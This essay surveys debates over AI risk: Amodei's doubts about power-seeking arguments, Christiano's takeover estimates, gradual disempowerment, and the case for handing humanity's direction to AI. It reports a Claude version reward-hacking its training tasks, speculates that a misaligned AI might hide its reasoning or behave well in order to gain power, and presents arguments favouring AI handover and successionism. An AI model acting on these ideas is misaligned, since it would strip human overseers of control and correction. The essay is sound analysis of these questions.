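Amodei objects to the claim that training would lead AI systems to seek power. In his account of the usual argument, a system trains on many tasks, such as writing apps and designing drugs, learns that power helps with all of them, and then keeps seeking power in the real world. He finds this too vague to count as proof, and he thinks people who don't build AI systems every day underestimate how often neat stories about them turn out wrong.

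In particular, Amodei says, the argument assumes that a system single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal. Anthropic's researchers have found that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives and characters from the human writing they learn from. Amodei believes that later training mostly selects among these characters rather than installing a new goal. Later training can also teach a system how to pursue a goal, much as a decent accountant tries to lower her client's taxes without breaking the law.

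One answer to Amodei's objection is that resources are still useful to a system with many goals. Most people have dozens of aims, and money and freedom from interference help with nearly all of them. MIRI also says its argument requires only persistence, not humanlike desires. Amodei's objection works better against the idea that nothing would hold a system back. Humans also want money and influence, and most never try to overthrow a government, though few have the opportunity.

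Much depends on whether a system would keep the restraint it learned from people once it became far more capable than they are. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil disagreed about how much it matters that today's systems mostly seem nice. MIRI gives this little weight, because a system that obeys when it is convenient may not obey otherwise. Some readers of thezvi's review thought Amodei was attacking a straw man, and another defended him. Either way, his point weakens the case that catastrophe is nearly certain more than the case for worry.

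### Could developers correct the faults step by step?

Another reply is that people will get many tries at making AI safe. Companies release a stronger model every few months, then find and fix its faults before releasing the next. Amodei describes a version of Claude that cheated on its training tasks against instructions, then began to behave as if it were a bad person in other ways too. Researchers fixed this by telling the model that cheating was welcome because it would help them understand the tasks. Amodei wants developers to combine such fixes with training in good character, tools for looking inside models, monitoring, and public reports of anything that goes wrong.

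A LessWrong reader objected to *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) that the analysis would change if AI systems spent several years capable enough to show dangerous faults but too weak to overpower humanity. Developers could learn a lot in that time.

Gradual correction works only if repairs that succeed on weak systems also hold on strong ones. A system that already had the wrong goal would have reason to resist a repair, and penalising it for suspicious reasoning might teach it to hide the reasoning. Amodei, who accepts part of this argument, thinks hidden traps in training are especially likely to matter when AI systems go from less powerful than people to more powerful, because they can then do far more, including deceive. MIRI expects the fatal mistake at the same point. Gradual correction is therefore a good reason to expect better-behaved systems before that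 point, but a weaker reason to expect them afterwards.

A third reply is that well-behaved AI systems could protect people from the bad ones. Amodei doubts this too, because companies train their systems in similar ways, so the systems might all fail together. Attack may also be easier than defence.

Critics also fault the book's evidence. A review in Lawfare called its thesis unproven, because nobody knows how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system would defeat humanity, or what will happen before the first superhuman system arrives. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found premises in the book that were not fully explained. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, called the book the nearest thing to a canonical case for doom, but said it lacked the evidence its title leads readers to expect.

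MIRI's argument is hard to test. If a system misbehaves, MIRI can treat this as support, and if it behaves well, MIRI can say that it is still weak or knows that someone is watching. Nobody can produce direct evidence of a failure that happens only once and leaves no survivors. That excuses the lack of evidence, but it doesn't justify putting the probability of such a failure above 90%.

### The more moderate version

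For all four premises to have a 90% chance of being true, each must be about 97% likely, given the ones before it. If each is 80% likely, the chance that all four are true is 41%. The risk of disaster could be higher than that, because there could be other routes to it. Still, a person can find every premise likely and think that humanity will probably survive, though the danger would be enormous.

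Amodei bases his case for the risk on the strange behaviours that AI systems pick up for many reasons, rather than on a general tendency to seek power. He says some of these behaviours will be persistent and some destructive. A model might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, decide that humans deserve extinction for the way they treat animals, or conclude that it is in a video game and has to defeat the other players. He considers misalignment a real risk, though he doesn't think first principles show that it is even probable.

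Paul Christiano has estimated the probability of an AI takeover. He led alignment work at OpenAI, where he helped invent the method of training models on human ratings of their answers, and he joined the OpenAI nonprofit's board in September 2026. He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems "call the shots" and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thinks many people would probably die, though not necessarily everyone.

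Christiano's first figures, in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), were for a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. He gave another figure in lectures in Toronto in November, reported in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), and two more in an interview published on 16 November, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026).

| Source | Estimate | Period | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, September | 4% | One year | All things considered |
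| Christiano, September | 15% | Three years | All things considered |
| Wells, November | "Something like a coin flip" | Three years | Development goes as fast as possible |
| Patel, November | "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" | One year | None stated |
| Patel, November | "Significantly more than a 10% risk" | One year | Developers take no precautions that slow them much |

The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, makes Christiano's estimate sound more precise than it was. He was choosing between two round numbers, one ten times the other. His estimate was for takeover within a year, not extinction. In September he had warned that his figures expressed subjective beliefs and did not come from a model.

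He also saw "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow down. The figure near 10% allows for the possibility that it does slow down, so dividing 10% by a third doesn't show that superintelligence would take over about 30% of the time.

Christiano's reasons resemble MIRI's, but he puts more emphasis on speed. Developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they have done. He thinks that once AI can do all the research needed to improve AI, algorithms might progress more in six months than they have in the past decade, which would leave little time to correct problems step by step. According to Patel's summary, Christiano thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, and that the hope is that AI systems will find a solution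 along the way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, observes that apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016.

His one-year estimate had more than doubled in about ten weeks. Constantin reports that he cited hundreds of mathematical results from AI in about a month, and METR's findings about Anthropic's pace. He now wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which he thinks could take six to twelve months. Otherwise, if the companies later slowed down for safety, a thief could use their methods to overtake them. He spoke as a private citizen and admitted that few people share this view.

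His most quoted line, from the Toronto lectures, is that an AI accident is the most likely cause of death for most people in the room (Gibbs 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). This is a much stronger claim than a 10% risk over one year. Cancer causes about a quarter of deaths in Canada, so for a Canadian audience, the lifetime risk of dying in an AI accident would have to be higher than that.

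### The Statement on Superintelligence

People can think that companies should stop without accepting that the risk is 90%, or even 10%. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published a Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence that would last until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. They don't say who would decide whether these conditions had been met.

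Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists some of the signatories, including Hinton and two other leading AI scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as the economist Daron Acemoğlu and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice also signed, as did Prince Harry and a papal adviser on AI. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later reported more than 50,000 signatures.

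Signatories disagree about what they signed. Russell says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, calls it a global ban. Several signatories want AI tools for particular problems such as disease, which is close to what Suleyman proposes.

The institute also released a poll in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. Its president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That figure seems to come from the finding that only 5% support the present lack of regulation, but the other 95% don't necessarily oppose a race.

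None of the signatories Hardin names heads a leading AI company. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed a one-sentence statement in 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but that committed them to much less than a prohibition would. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that there was a decent chance that much more drastic action would eventually be justified, but that it would require stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger. If MIRI is right about the first critical try, that evidence could arrive too late to act on.

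## The case that people would lose influence without any takeover

MIRI and Christiano worry about AI systems that seize power. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher in Prague, and five co-authors think people could lose power even if no AI system tried to take it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025) and a conference version called *Position*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary improvements in AI could weaken people's influence over the economy, the state and culture until people could not regain it. They count this as an existential catastrophe because humanity would permanently lose its say over its own future. They think it could end in extinction, since keeping billions of people alive and well takes a lot of resources. By October 2026 the idea had reached mainstream news, in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*.

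Gradual disempowerment, unlike a handover, can happen without anyone deciding to give up control. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) reports that many people in San Francisco consider a handover one of the better outcomes.

### Why societies have served people

In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit argues that to the extent that civilisation serves people, it does so mostly because they are extremely useful to economies and states and because cultures spread through them. If human thinking stops being useful, he expects these systems to gradually stop serving people. Laws and common decency also protect people, but so far governments' and employers' need for workers has reinforced those protections.

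People have economic influence because they can refuse to work and can choose what to buy. Nearly everyone has some labour to sell, whereas a few people own most of the capital. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) points out that nobody can accumulate brains the way investors accumulate machines.

*The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays by Drago and Laine (2025), describes how companies might stop needing that labour. They imagine an AI system in 2030 that does a junior analyst's work faster and better for $10,000 a year, at most a fifth of what the analyst costs. A company that buys the system stops hiring juniors, then lays off managers as better systems arrive, and eventually its board replaces the chief executive with AI. Bosses who like their staff can't put this off for long, because competitors that automate will undercut them. Drago and Laine admit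 that regulation, unions and sceptical managers could slow this down, and that replacing the chief executive is speculative. If wages fell far enough, which depends on how the economy adjusts, companies would also have less reason to make what ordinary people want to buy.

Governments have needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and to police other people. In East Germany's last years, its secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants, together roughly one for every 60 inhabitants. Page (2026) warns in *AI and democracy* that AI could watch every citizen at a fraction of that cost. If a government needs fewer people to carry out its orders, it has less to fear from those who refuse.

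Cultures have needed people to keep them going. A creed that made its followers starve or stop having children would usually die out with them, so the creeds that lasted had to be compatible with human life. If AI systems make most of the songs, news and arguments, an idea could spread even if it harmed everyone who adopted it. AI could also change what people want. In *Post AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, Kulveit compares future humans to a five-year-old whose parents can usually change her preferences, often just by pointing out consequences or showing her something new.

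### How one loss speeds up another

Humanity could be disempowered without anyone wanting it. Suppose a delivery company automates its warehouses and uses some of the savings to lobby against a rule that a person must approve every dismissal. The government now relies on the company for revenue, so it drops the rule, and other companies automate faster. People who have lost their jobs spend more of the day with AI companions and AI-made news. Some of them come to see human supervision as a selfish habit that slows everything down, and they vote for candidates who promise less of it.

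One of Kulveit's co-authors worries most about this last change of mind. He is more afraid that people will come to believe in giving AI as much power as possible, as quickly as possible, than that they will fail to get a basic income.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the most detailed criticism of the paper, Tom Davidson asks why the feedback couldn't preserve people's influence instead of eroding it. Voters have power today and could use it to protect their incomes, and people with incomes could keep paying for culture that suits them. He has a point, because feedback can explain why a decline speeds up but not why it begins. The decline would most likely begin with the loss of wages, since companies would have a reason to cut them even if nobody's political views had changed.

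### Why obedient AI would not be enough

This argument applies even if no AI system is hostile and each does exactly what its owner wants. The owner is usually a company or a ministry with rivals and a budget. If a bank would make more money by closing its rural branches and dismissing the staff, an obedient AI system will help it do so. Developers could solve alignment, in the sense of making AI systems obey their owners, and institutions would still have strong incentives to stop depending on people.

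Davidson thinks the convincing versions of this scenario either require misaligned AI or end with a small group of humans in charge. Kulveit replied that this depends on what "aligned" means. He agrees that people would be safe if it means that AI does what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, but he thinks people could still lose control if it means only that AI does what its developer wants and approves.

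Kulveit uses AI in government as an example. If the systems serve the state as an institution, officials may end up rubber-stamping decisions they no longer understand. If they serve the president personally, a republic turns into something close to a dictatorship. He compares the officials to the British king, who has almost no say in how the taxes collected in his name are spent. One reader objected that kings didn't lose their power so quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, and Parliament replaced James II. The British monarchy therefore illustrates where gradual disempowerment might end better than it illustrates how it would happen.

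### A government that stops living on wages

A hypothetical country gets all its revenue from taxes on wages and on five AI companies of equal size. The invented figures below show how much of a year's revenue the government would lose if every worker went on strike for a month, or if one of the companies left for a year.

| Stage | Revenue from wages | Revenue from AI companies | Lost in a month-long strike | Lost if one company leaves |
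|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 7.5% | 2% |
| 2 | 60% | 40% | 5% | 8% |
| 3 | 25% | 75% | 2.1% | 15% |
| 4 | 2% | 98% | 0.2% | 19.6% |

At stage 1, a government that angers most of its people risks its budget as well as the next election. It also has a financial reason to keep them healthy and educated, because healthy, educated people tend to earn more and pay more tax. At stage 2, losing one company costs the government more than a month-long general strike, which gives ministers a new reason to side with the company when its interests conflict with those of voters. A strike would still hurt because it would also stop much of the companies' own business, an effect the table leaves out.

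By stage 3 many households live on payments from the state, and schooling no longer raises enough tax revenue to cover its cost. Voters can throw the government out, but the next one will depend on the same five companies. At stage 4 people have nothing left to withhold except their votes, and those votes count only if officials, police and the AI systems that work for them carry out the result. People have the same legal rights at all four stages, but the government faces weaker consequences at each stage for ignoring them.

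The government might not even get the money. In the model from *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), most of the lasting surplus from automation takes the form of payments for AI technology, which companies can easily move across borders, so ordinary corporate tax collects almost none of it. A levy on AI revenue, or on the payments that leave the country, does reach the surplus, though a high enough rate lowers output. Companies find such a levy hard to avoid because it applies wherever their customers are. Even though the levy depends on customers, a boycott would give people who live on government payments little hold over the government, because they would be spending the government's own money.

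Lawmakers have begun to consider such taxes. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how, within a few years, a mostly theoretical debate about "robot taxes" became concrete discussions in federal and state government. *Position* (2026) urges governments to tax AI use before they lose any incentive to look after their citizens. Acting early makes sense because voters have more leverage at stage 1 than they will later. But a successful tax would also make the state more dependent on AI companies. The tax could keep people out of poverty without restoring any of the power they had as workers.

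### What oil-rich states show

Drago and Laine call this loss of incentive the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse, the tendency of some countries with plenty of oil or minerals to grow slowly and stay poor. A rentier state lives mostly on income from such resources rather than on taxing its people's work, so it gains little by investing in them. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has more than $24 trillion in untapped minerals, yet in 2024 about 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day. However, the World Bank blames this poverty on the country's long history of conflict, instability and authoritarian rule, so it may have had little to do with how the state raises money.

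Drago and Laine quote a more informative comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea were both desperately poor in the 1970s, and each then spent decades under a single autocrat. From 1995 to 2014, both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from resources. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept the oil money. These figures make it very hard to believe *Position*'s claim that most of Oman's citizens live in abject poverty.

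Eibl and Hertog think autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. If so, Oman is a counterexample to the simple version of the resource curse but supports the idea behind it, that rulers look after people who can hurt them. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would work against a government with AI surveillance and armed drones. Oman also shows that a state can look after people well without giving them much say in how it is run.

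Norway is the best counterexample. Its oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, over $300,000 per person, and its people are among the happiest in the world. When it discovered oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with a competent civil service and little corruption. Masi and Ricciuti (2019), whom Drago and Laine also cite, found that most countries became less democratic after finding oil, but that those that already had fairly strong democracies did not. This is encouraging for today's democracies. But oil supplies only about 30% of Norway's revenue, compared with 75% of Saudi Arabia's, so Norway has never come near stage 3. Its success shows that good institutions can handle a great deal of unearned money while the state still needs its workers.

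Researchers also disagree about whether oil causes bad government, since a country may instead depend on oil because a bad government kept other industries from growing. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods and found that greater reliance on resources did not make them more authoritarian. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross (2014) replied that oil did hinder democracy from the 1970s onwards, when governments took over their oil industries and kept far more of the profits. If they are right, the harm depends on who collects the income, which is also the main question about AI.

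Some differences between AI and oil strengthen this argument, and others weaken it. People have to drill for oil and guard the pipelines, whereas AI and robots could eventually do even the guarding, and AI won't run out. But an oilfield keeps its value even if its owner does nothing, while an AI company has to keep up with rivals that release better or cheaper models every few months. Strong competition could pass much of the gain on to customers and leave no company with enough power to dominate a government.

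### Everyone, or only most people?

Davidson accepts that human wages may disappear, but he points out that humans will still own the capital and that AI could invest it well for them. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners. If they earn wages, competition between copies could push wages down to the cost of running a copy, and governments could tax whatever was left. He concludes that economic power would probably end up with a small number of humans. He guesses that a few people gaining extreme power or misaligned AI causing a catastrophe is ten times more likely than all humans losing power after developers have solved alignment.

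This is a good objection to the paper's claim about humanity as a whole, but it's much less reassuring to most people. Someone with no job and no shares gains little from having human owners if those owners ignore him. Having human owners matters more for what could happen later, since they might still decide to share what they have.

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks power will stay more widely spread than that. In *Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), he asked when humans were ever in control. He noted that people were already copying a leading AI model for very small sums, and he expects plenty of human ownership, with checks and balances. He also observed that one person has almost no bargaining power against a society united against him, but that this rarely harms him because other people seldom collude. He found no real argument in the paper that AI systems would collude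 against humans.

Kulveit's argument doesn't depend on collusion, because a thousand companies can each stop hiring without talking to one another. Cowen's point about ownership is more important. If most households owned AI systems that earned them money, they would lose much less when their wages disappeared. Drago and Laine want a similar outcome, and propose building AI that helps people do their jobs and later AI that answers to individual users. They also propose stronger democratic institutions, and better defences against AI disasters so that fear of disaster doesn't lead governments to centralise control. AI that helps people do their jobs keeps them useful only while a person working with AI does better than AI alone.

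### Votes, property and loyal advisers

*How to Count AIs* (2026) makes the simplest case for optimism, that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Pensioners are good evidence for this view, since most do no paid work, yet political parties in rich democracies work hard to win their votes. But pensioners have allies in workers, who expect to grow old themselves and whom the government still needs. Voters would have no such allies if nobody worked.

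David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told 80,000 Hours that people living on a basic income might become something like full-time activists, because their only way to get ahead would be to persuade the government to give their group more. They might also have to compete with AI for sympathy. The resources that support one human could run perhaps millions of virtual beings that seemed kinder and more deserving, so some people might come to see supporting the human as wasteful.

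Property could protect people without requiring a vote on every payment. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Guive Assadi defends property as a stable way for different parties to coordinate. Owners generally have a reason to respect one another's property, because one successful seizure may encourage others. Kulveit objects that a property right is often just a row in a database run by a state or a company, and lasts only while the state is willing and able to enforce it. People who live on investments are also more exposed than people who live on wages, because a worker who loses her savings can earn more, while a pensioner who loses his pension may have nothing. Owners can also fall behind without losing anything they own. Duvenaud's example is the English aristocracy, which owned the land but mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution.

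AI might help people defend their interests. Davidson thinks that truthful AI advisers could warn voters and leaders that they were about to lose control. Page says citizens could use AI to check politicians' claims and look into their finances. Activists in Brazil did something like this in 2016 with Rosie, a program that picks out suspicious expense claims by members of parliament. In an experiment with about 3,000 people that Page cites, using AI to investigate political questions made people better informed, but only about as much as ordinary web searches did. Such tools could help people organise while they still have leverage, but at stage 4 voters would have few ways to stop the government from ignoring them, even if an AI adviser told them exactly how it was doing so.

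### Would competition force people to delegate?

Davidson doubts that leaders would compete so fiercely that they lost control themselves. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, governments can regulate the companies, and the leaders deal with one another repeatedly, so they have reason to cooperate. They would also have superintelligent advisers telling them where the race was heading.

A co-author replied that people who would all gain from a deal can still fail to agree on how to divide the gains. Some leaders might also be happy to stay rich and powerful for a hundred years and let their AI do as it pleases afterwards. Once a few accepted that bargain, others might have to accept it too or fall behind. AI companies already reason similarly when they say that somebody else would build powerful AI if they stopped.

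The competitive pressure to hand decisions to AI probably depends on the decision. A company that insists on human accountants will lose customers to a cheaper rival, and an army that waits for human approval might lose a battle. But a country that lets people decide how to run its schools won't quickly lose its citizens to a more automated neighbour. So competition gives people strong reasons to hand over routine work and some military decisions, but much weaker reasons to let AI choose a society's aims.

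Davidson also expects a gradual loss of influence to leave time for people to notice and respond, with AI's help. This is a real advantage over a sudden takeover. But people need influence to respond, and they would have less of it by the time they noticed. A country could do much more about the problem if it recognised it at stage 1 than at stage 3.

### Early signs

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022. If that share rose towards the figures for oil-rich states, and most of it came from AI companies, they would take it as a sign that the intelligence curse was taking hold. But this would show only that governments had less need of workers, so how governments then behaved would be a better test. If a country reached stage 3, which none has yet, and still paid for good schools and changed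 its policies after elections, even when its AI companies objected, Kulveit's argument would look much weaker.

There is already some evidence about individuals. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude to find those that could give people false beliefs, replace their value judgements with the AI's, or lead them to act against their own values. Some users asked for word-for-word romantic messages over 50 to 100 exchanges or more, and apparently sent them almost unchanged. Some later regretted messages they had sent, saying things like "it wasn't me".

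Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, though different people may have started sending in ratings.

Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. This suggests that people don't always recognise at the time whether an AI is good for them, though they may learn from experience. That matters for Davidson's view of culture, because he expects people to prefer AI that is good for them and to copy those who flourish with it.

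The study measures what happens in single conversations, so it can't show whether people are losing influence over governments or economies. Sharma and colleagues suggest how these conversations might contribute to such a loss. People will probably compete with other people who use AI before they have to compete with AI systems that work alone. If teams that let the AI make the judgements win, even when its choices don't reflect what their human members value, economically and culturally important work could drift away from human values while people are still doing part of it.

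## Whether AI should be allowed to direct humanity's future

In Kulveit's account, people lose their influence without deciding to give it up. Some people who work on AI think humanity should give up control deliberately, once machines exist that would govern more wisely and kindly than people do. They call this a handover, or handoff, and it would give AI lasting authority over humanity's direction. Opponents reply that nobody could be sure beforehand that an AI would govern better, and some add that people should govern themselves even if they do it worse.

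The blogger Scott Alexander defended letting AI direct humanity's future in his October 2026 essay *Against Against Handover*. He treats the state as a service provider that people may replace if they find a better one. Teslo, a scientist and writer, attacked his argument in November.

### From delegation to succession

People already delegate decisions to machines. A hospital might let an AI system choose which scans its doctors read first, but the doctors still set the aim, can compare the results with last year's, and can go back to the old method. If an AI were given full control over humanity's future, it would choose the aims too, and people could not count on getting their authority back.

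There are many possible arrangements in between. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists Alexander's five versions as Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. Turkey's army saw itself as the guardian of Kemal Atatürk's secular republic, and several times it removed an elected government and later returned power to civilians. "Kemalist AI" therefore suggests an AI that steps in only when politics goes badly wrong. A guardian that intervened once in twenty years would leave most of politics to people, though they would always know that it could overrule them. "President Claude" suggests an AI that holds high office, and "Parliament of Angels" suggests several that deliberate together. A night-watchman state protects people from violence, theft and fraud and otherwise leaves them alone, so "Night Watchman" suggests an AI with the same limited role.

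Teslo thinks Alexander favours the fifth version, in which people build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it is fully aligned, and ask it to "arrange the world as you see fit". She thinks the most concrete account of a handover is *AI 2040*, a proposal by prominent members of the AI safety community.

Alexander distinguishes handover from successionism, the view that AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth even at the expense of human interests. Supporters of handover put human interests first, but think aligned AI might serve those interests best if it were in charge. According to Parekh's summary, Alexander says almost everyone in AI safety opposes successionism.

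A few people hold the successionist view that AI could acceptably replace humanity. In her essay *The Silicon Man*, Ginevra Lily Davis proposes that humanity's purpose might be to create its successors. She compares people to a bootloader, the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the operating system. Elon Musk uses the same word. Teslo writes that Musk first took an interest in AI to fight the successionism of Google's co-founder Larry Page, but now seems to accept the idea. Teslo has also overheard people say that it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better took their place.

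As Good saw, whether the replacement was better would depend partly on whether the machines were conscious. Nobody has a reliable test for consciousness, so a successionist would risk replacing eight billion conscious people with machines that experience nothing.

### The argument from better decisions

Supporters of letting AI direct humanity's future start from the idea that a superintelligence could be better than people at ethics as well as at science. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom wrote that if ethics is a matter of thinking well, a superintelligence could easily surpass humans at it. He added that its designers would still have to choose its original motives.

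Arguments for giving AI control often use the example of self-driving cars. Once statistics show that these cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less. By the same reasoning, once AI can prevent disasters better than any person, it would be irrational or even unethical to refuse it control. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, attributes this reasoning to Amodei and others. But the passenger in a self-driving car still chooses where to go. Statistics can also settle which driver to prefer because nearly everyone agrees that fewer crashes are better, whereas people don't agree on how to measure whether a society has chosen the right aims.

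The most detailed argument that AI should choose the aims comes from a blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog and was a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, claims three advantages for AI:

- **Virtue.** Evolution didn't select people for goodness, whereas developers can build AI to be honest and compassionate.
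- **Intelligence.** Future decisions, such as how to divide the resources of space without a ruinous contest, may be too hard for people.
- **Speed.** During an intelligence explosion, some threats might require an answer faster than any human could give one.

Bentham's Bulldog also thinks humanity is probably making serious moral mistakes, because nearly every past society did. Most people have never thought about the suffering of wild animals, for example, and might not care much if a superintelligence told them it was important. They could in the same way neglect digital minds (conscious AI systems), which might eventually vastly outnumber humans.

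Philosophers also disagree about what the best future would be. Some think that adding any happy life improves the world, while others think the life must be happy enough. A galaxy full of barely happy people might be close to ideal on the first view and worse than an empty galaxy on the second. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a future based on a compromise among reasonable moral theories would have less than a tenth of the value of the best one, and that a future that nobody guided by moral values would have less than a tenth of the value of the compromise. If so, leaving people in charge would waste more than 99% of the future's potential value.

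These fractions are guesses, and the lower one also assumes that people in future will give little thought to what is right, even with superintelligent advisers. The argument partly concerns beings other than humans, so it doesn't quite fit Alexander's definition, in which people put their own interests first. Bentham's Bulldog suggests a compromise in which people keep the solar system and AI decides what happens in the rest of the universe. Someone who cares mainly about her family and country would lose little under this compromise and gain little from the 99%.

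### When it would be safe to hand over

Alexander's fifth version has one stated condition, that people first satisfy themselves that the AI is fully aligned. Bentham's Bulldog sets six.

| Condition | What people should see first |
|---|---|
| Alignment | Strong evidence that the AI isn't scheming, either from good conduct when it could have misbehaved or from tools that reveal its motives |
| Philosophical skill | A real interest in moral truth, perhaps confirmed by asking philosophers whether it outdoes the best humans |
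| No lock-in | Willingness to change its values in response to new evidence |
| Coherence | Stable preferences that change only for good reasons |
| Intelligence | Immense superiority to people before it makes most decisions |
| Testing | Good decisions in smaller matters, such as running a company, then a period as an adviser on large ones |

By this standard, nobody should hand over anything important to AI today. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog says current models lack stable preferences, but would already prefer Claude's decisions to those of most presidents if Claude were coherent enough for the job.

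One condition requires people to confirm that the AI is aligned, but another requires them to choose an AI whose values will change as it reflects. The values it governs by a century later might not be the ones they checked. Bentham's Bulldog answers that once people trust the AI's philosophical skill, they can ask it whether its new values are objectively right. But people who had fallen behind the AI in philosophy couldn't judge its answer, so they would have to rely on that trust.

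The case for speed conflicts with the testing condition in much the same way. If an intelligence explosion leaves no time for human decisions, so that AI has to take charge, it also leaves little time for a trial period. Bentham's Bulldog remarks that in 500 years people will either know whether they have solved alignment or be dead. This suggests waiting, and the essay is about whether to hand over control to AI, not when.

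### Consent and self-government

Teslo finds it hard to see what democracy would mean after a handover of power to AI, or when most of humanity would get to agree to the handover. A man who builds AI at a large company told her that he didn't prefer rule by AI but could see no other outcome once superintelligence arrived. She thought he sounded as if someone else had already decided the question.

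Bentham's Bulldog replies that citizens already hand power to elected representatives, that children can't vote, and that nobody expects people who know nothing about cancer to choose cancer treatments. None of these comparisons fits a handover to AI well, because voters can dismiss their representatives, children grow up and get the vote, and patients can refuse treatment.

The blogger also replies that if most future minds are digital, keeping power in human hands would disenfranchise far more beings than a handover would. Governments could give AI systems political rights, and the systems would eventually become the majority without any breach of liberal principles. But AI systems, unlike people, can copy themselves. In a country with 50 million human voters, a company that could afford to run 60 million copies of one system would win every election. Equal votes make sense partly because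 nobody can manufacture voters, so a country that gave AI the vote would need some other rule for sharing power.

The deeper disagreement is whether self-government matters only for its results. Bentham's Bulldog thinks it plausibly does, and if so, a better decision-maker has the better claim to rule. Many people disagree. A woman whose mother would choose a better job, flat and husband for her than she would still has good reason to make her own choices. Governor Wes Moore of Maryland argues in religious terms that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents".

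The comparison with the daughter is limited because her mistakes mostly hurt her, whereas a government's mistakes can kill people who voted against it. Self-government is therefore a weak reason to keep a slower human in charge of air traffic control. It is a much stronger reason for people to keep deciding what their children learn or how much inequality to accept, where part of what makes a decision good is that the people who live with it made it.

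### Trusting a ruler nobody can remove

A bad elected government usually lasts a few years, but an AI strong enough to protect the world from every rival would also be strong enough to keep its position. People would therefore have to judge the AI correctly before giving it power.

Teslo asks how anyone could determine that an AI was benevolent. A good record in smaller jobs wouldn't settle the question. MIRI's worry about tests applies here too, because an AI with bad goals might run a company well in order to be given control of the world. Tools that reveal a system's motives would provide better evidence, if researchers could make them reliable.

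Even a benevolent AI would need somebody's idea of what is good. Bentham's Bulldog wants it to follow the moral truth if there is one, and otherwise to act like a parliament whose seats match the views people would hold after ideal reflection. In the essay's example, 50% of the seats go to people who want the greatest total welfare, 30% to those who give priority to particular people over possible ones, and 20% to those who think a new life must be happy enough to count as an improvement. But the AI would have to work out these shares itself, and nobody could check them against a real vote. A devout Catholic might also find that none of the groups in the example represents her views.

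Whoever built the AI could design it to serve their own interests. To prevent this, Bentham's Bulldog proposes either an international project or handing control to AI systems from several companies, which could act only when they agreed. Requiring agreement would help against one greedy company, but much less if the companies trained their systems so similarly that they all failed together, as Amodei fears.

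### How common the view is

According to Parekh, Teslo estimates that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community outside the big companies holds some version of the handover view, and that the share is higher among people in core roles at those companies. Her estimate is an impression from a few weeks of conversations, and it includes both people who welcome a handover and people who are resigned to it. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, repeats the figure as the share who support handover, which is a stronger claim.

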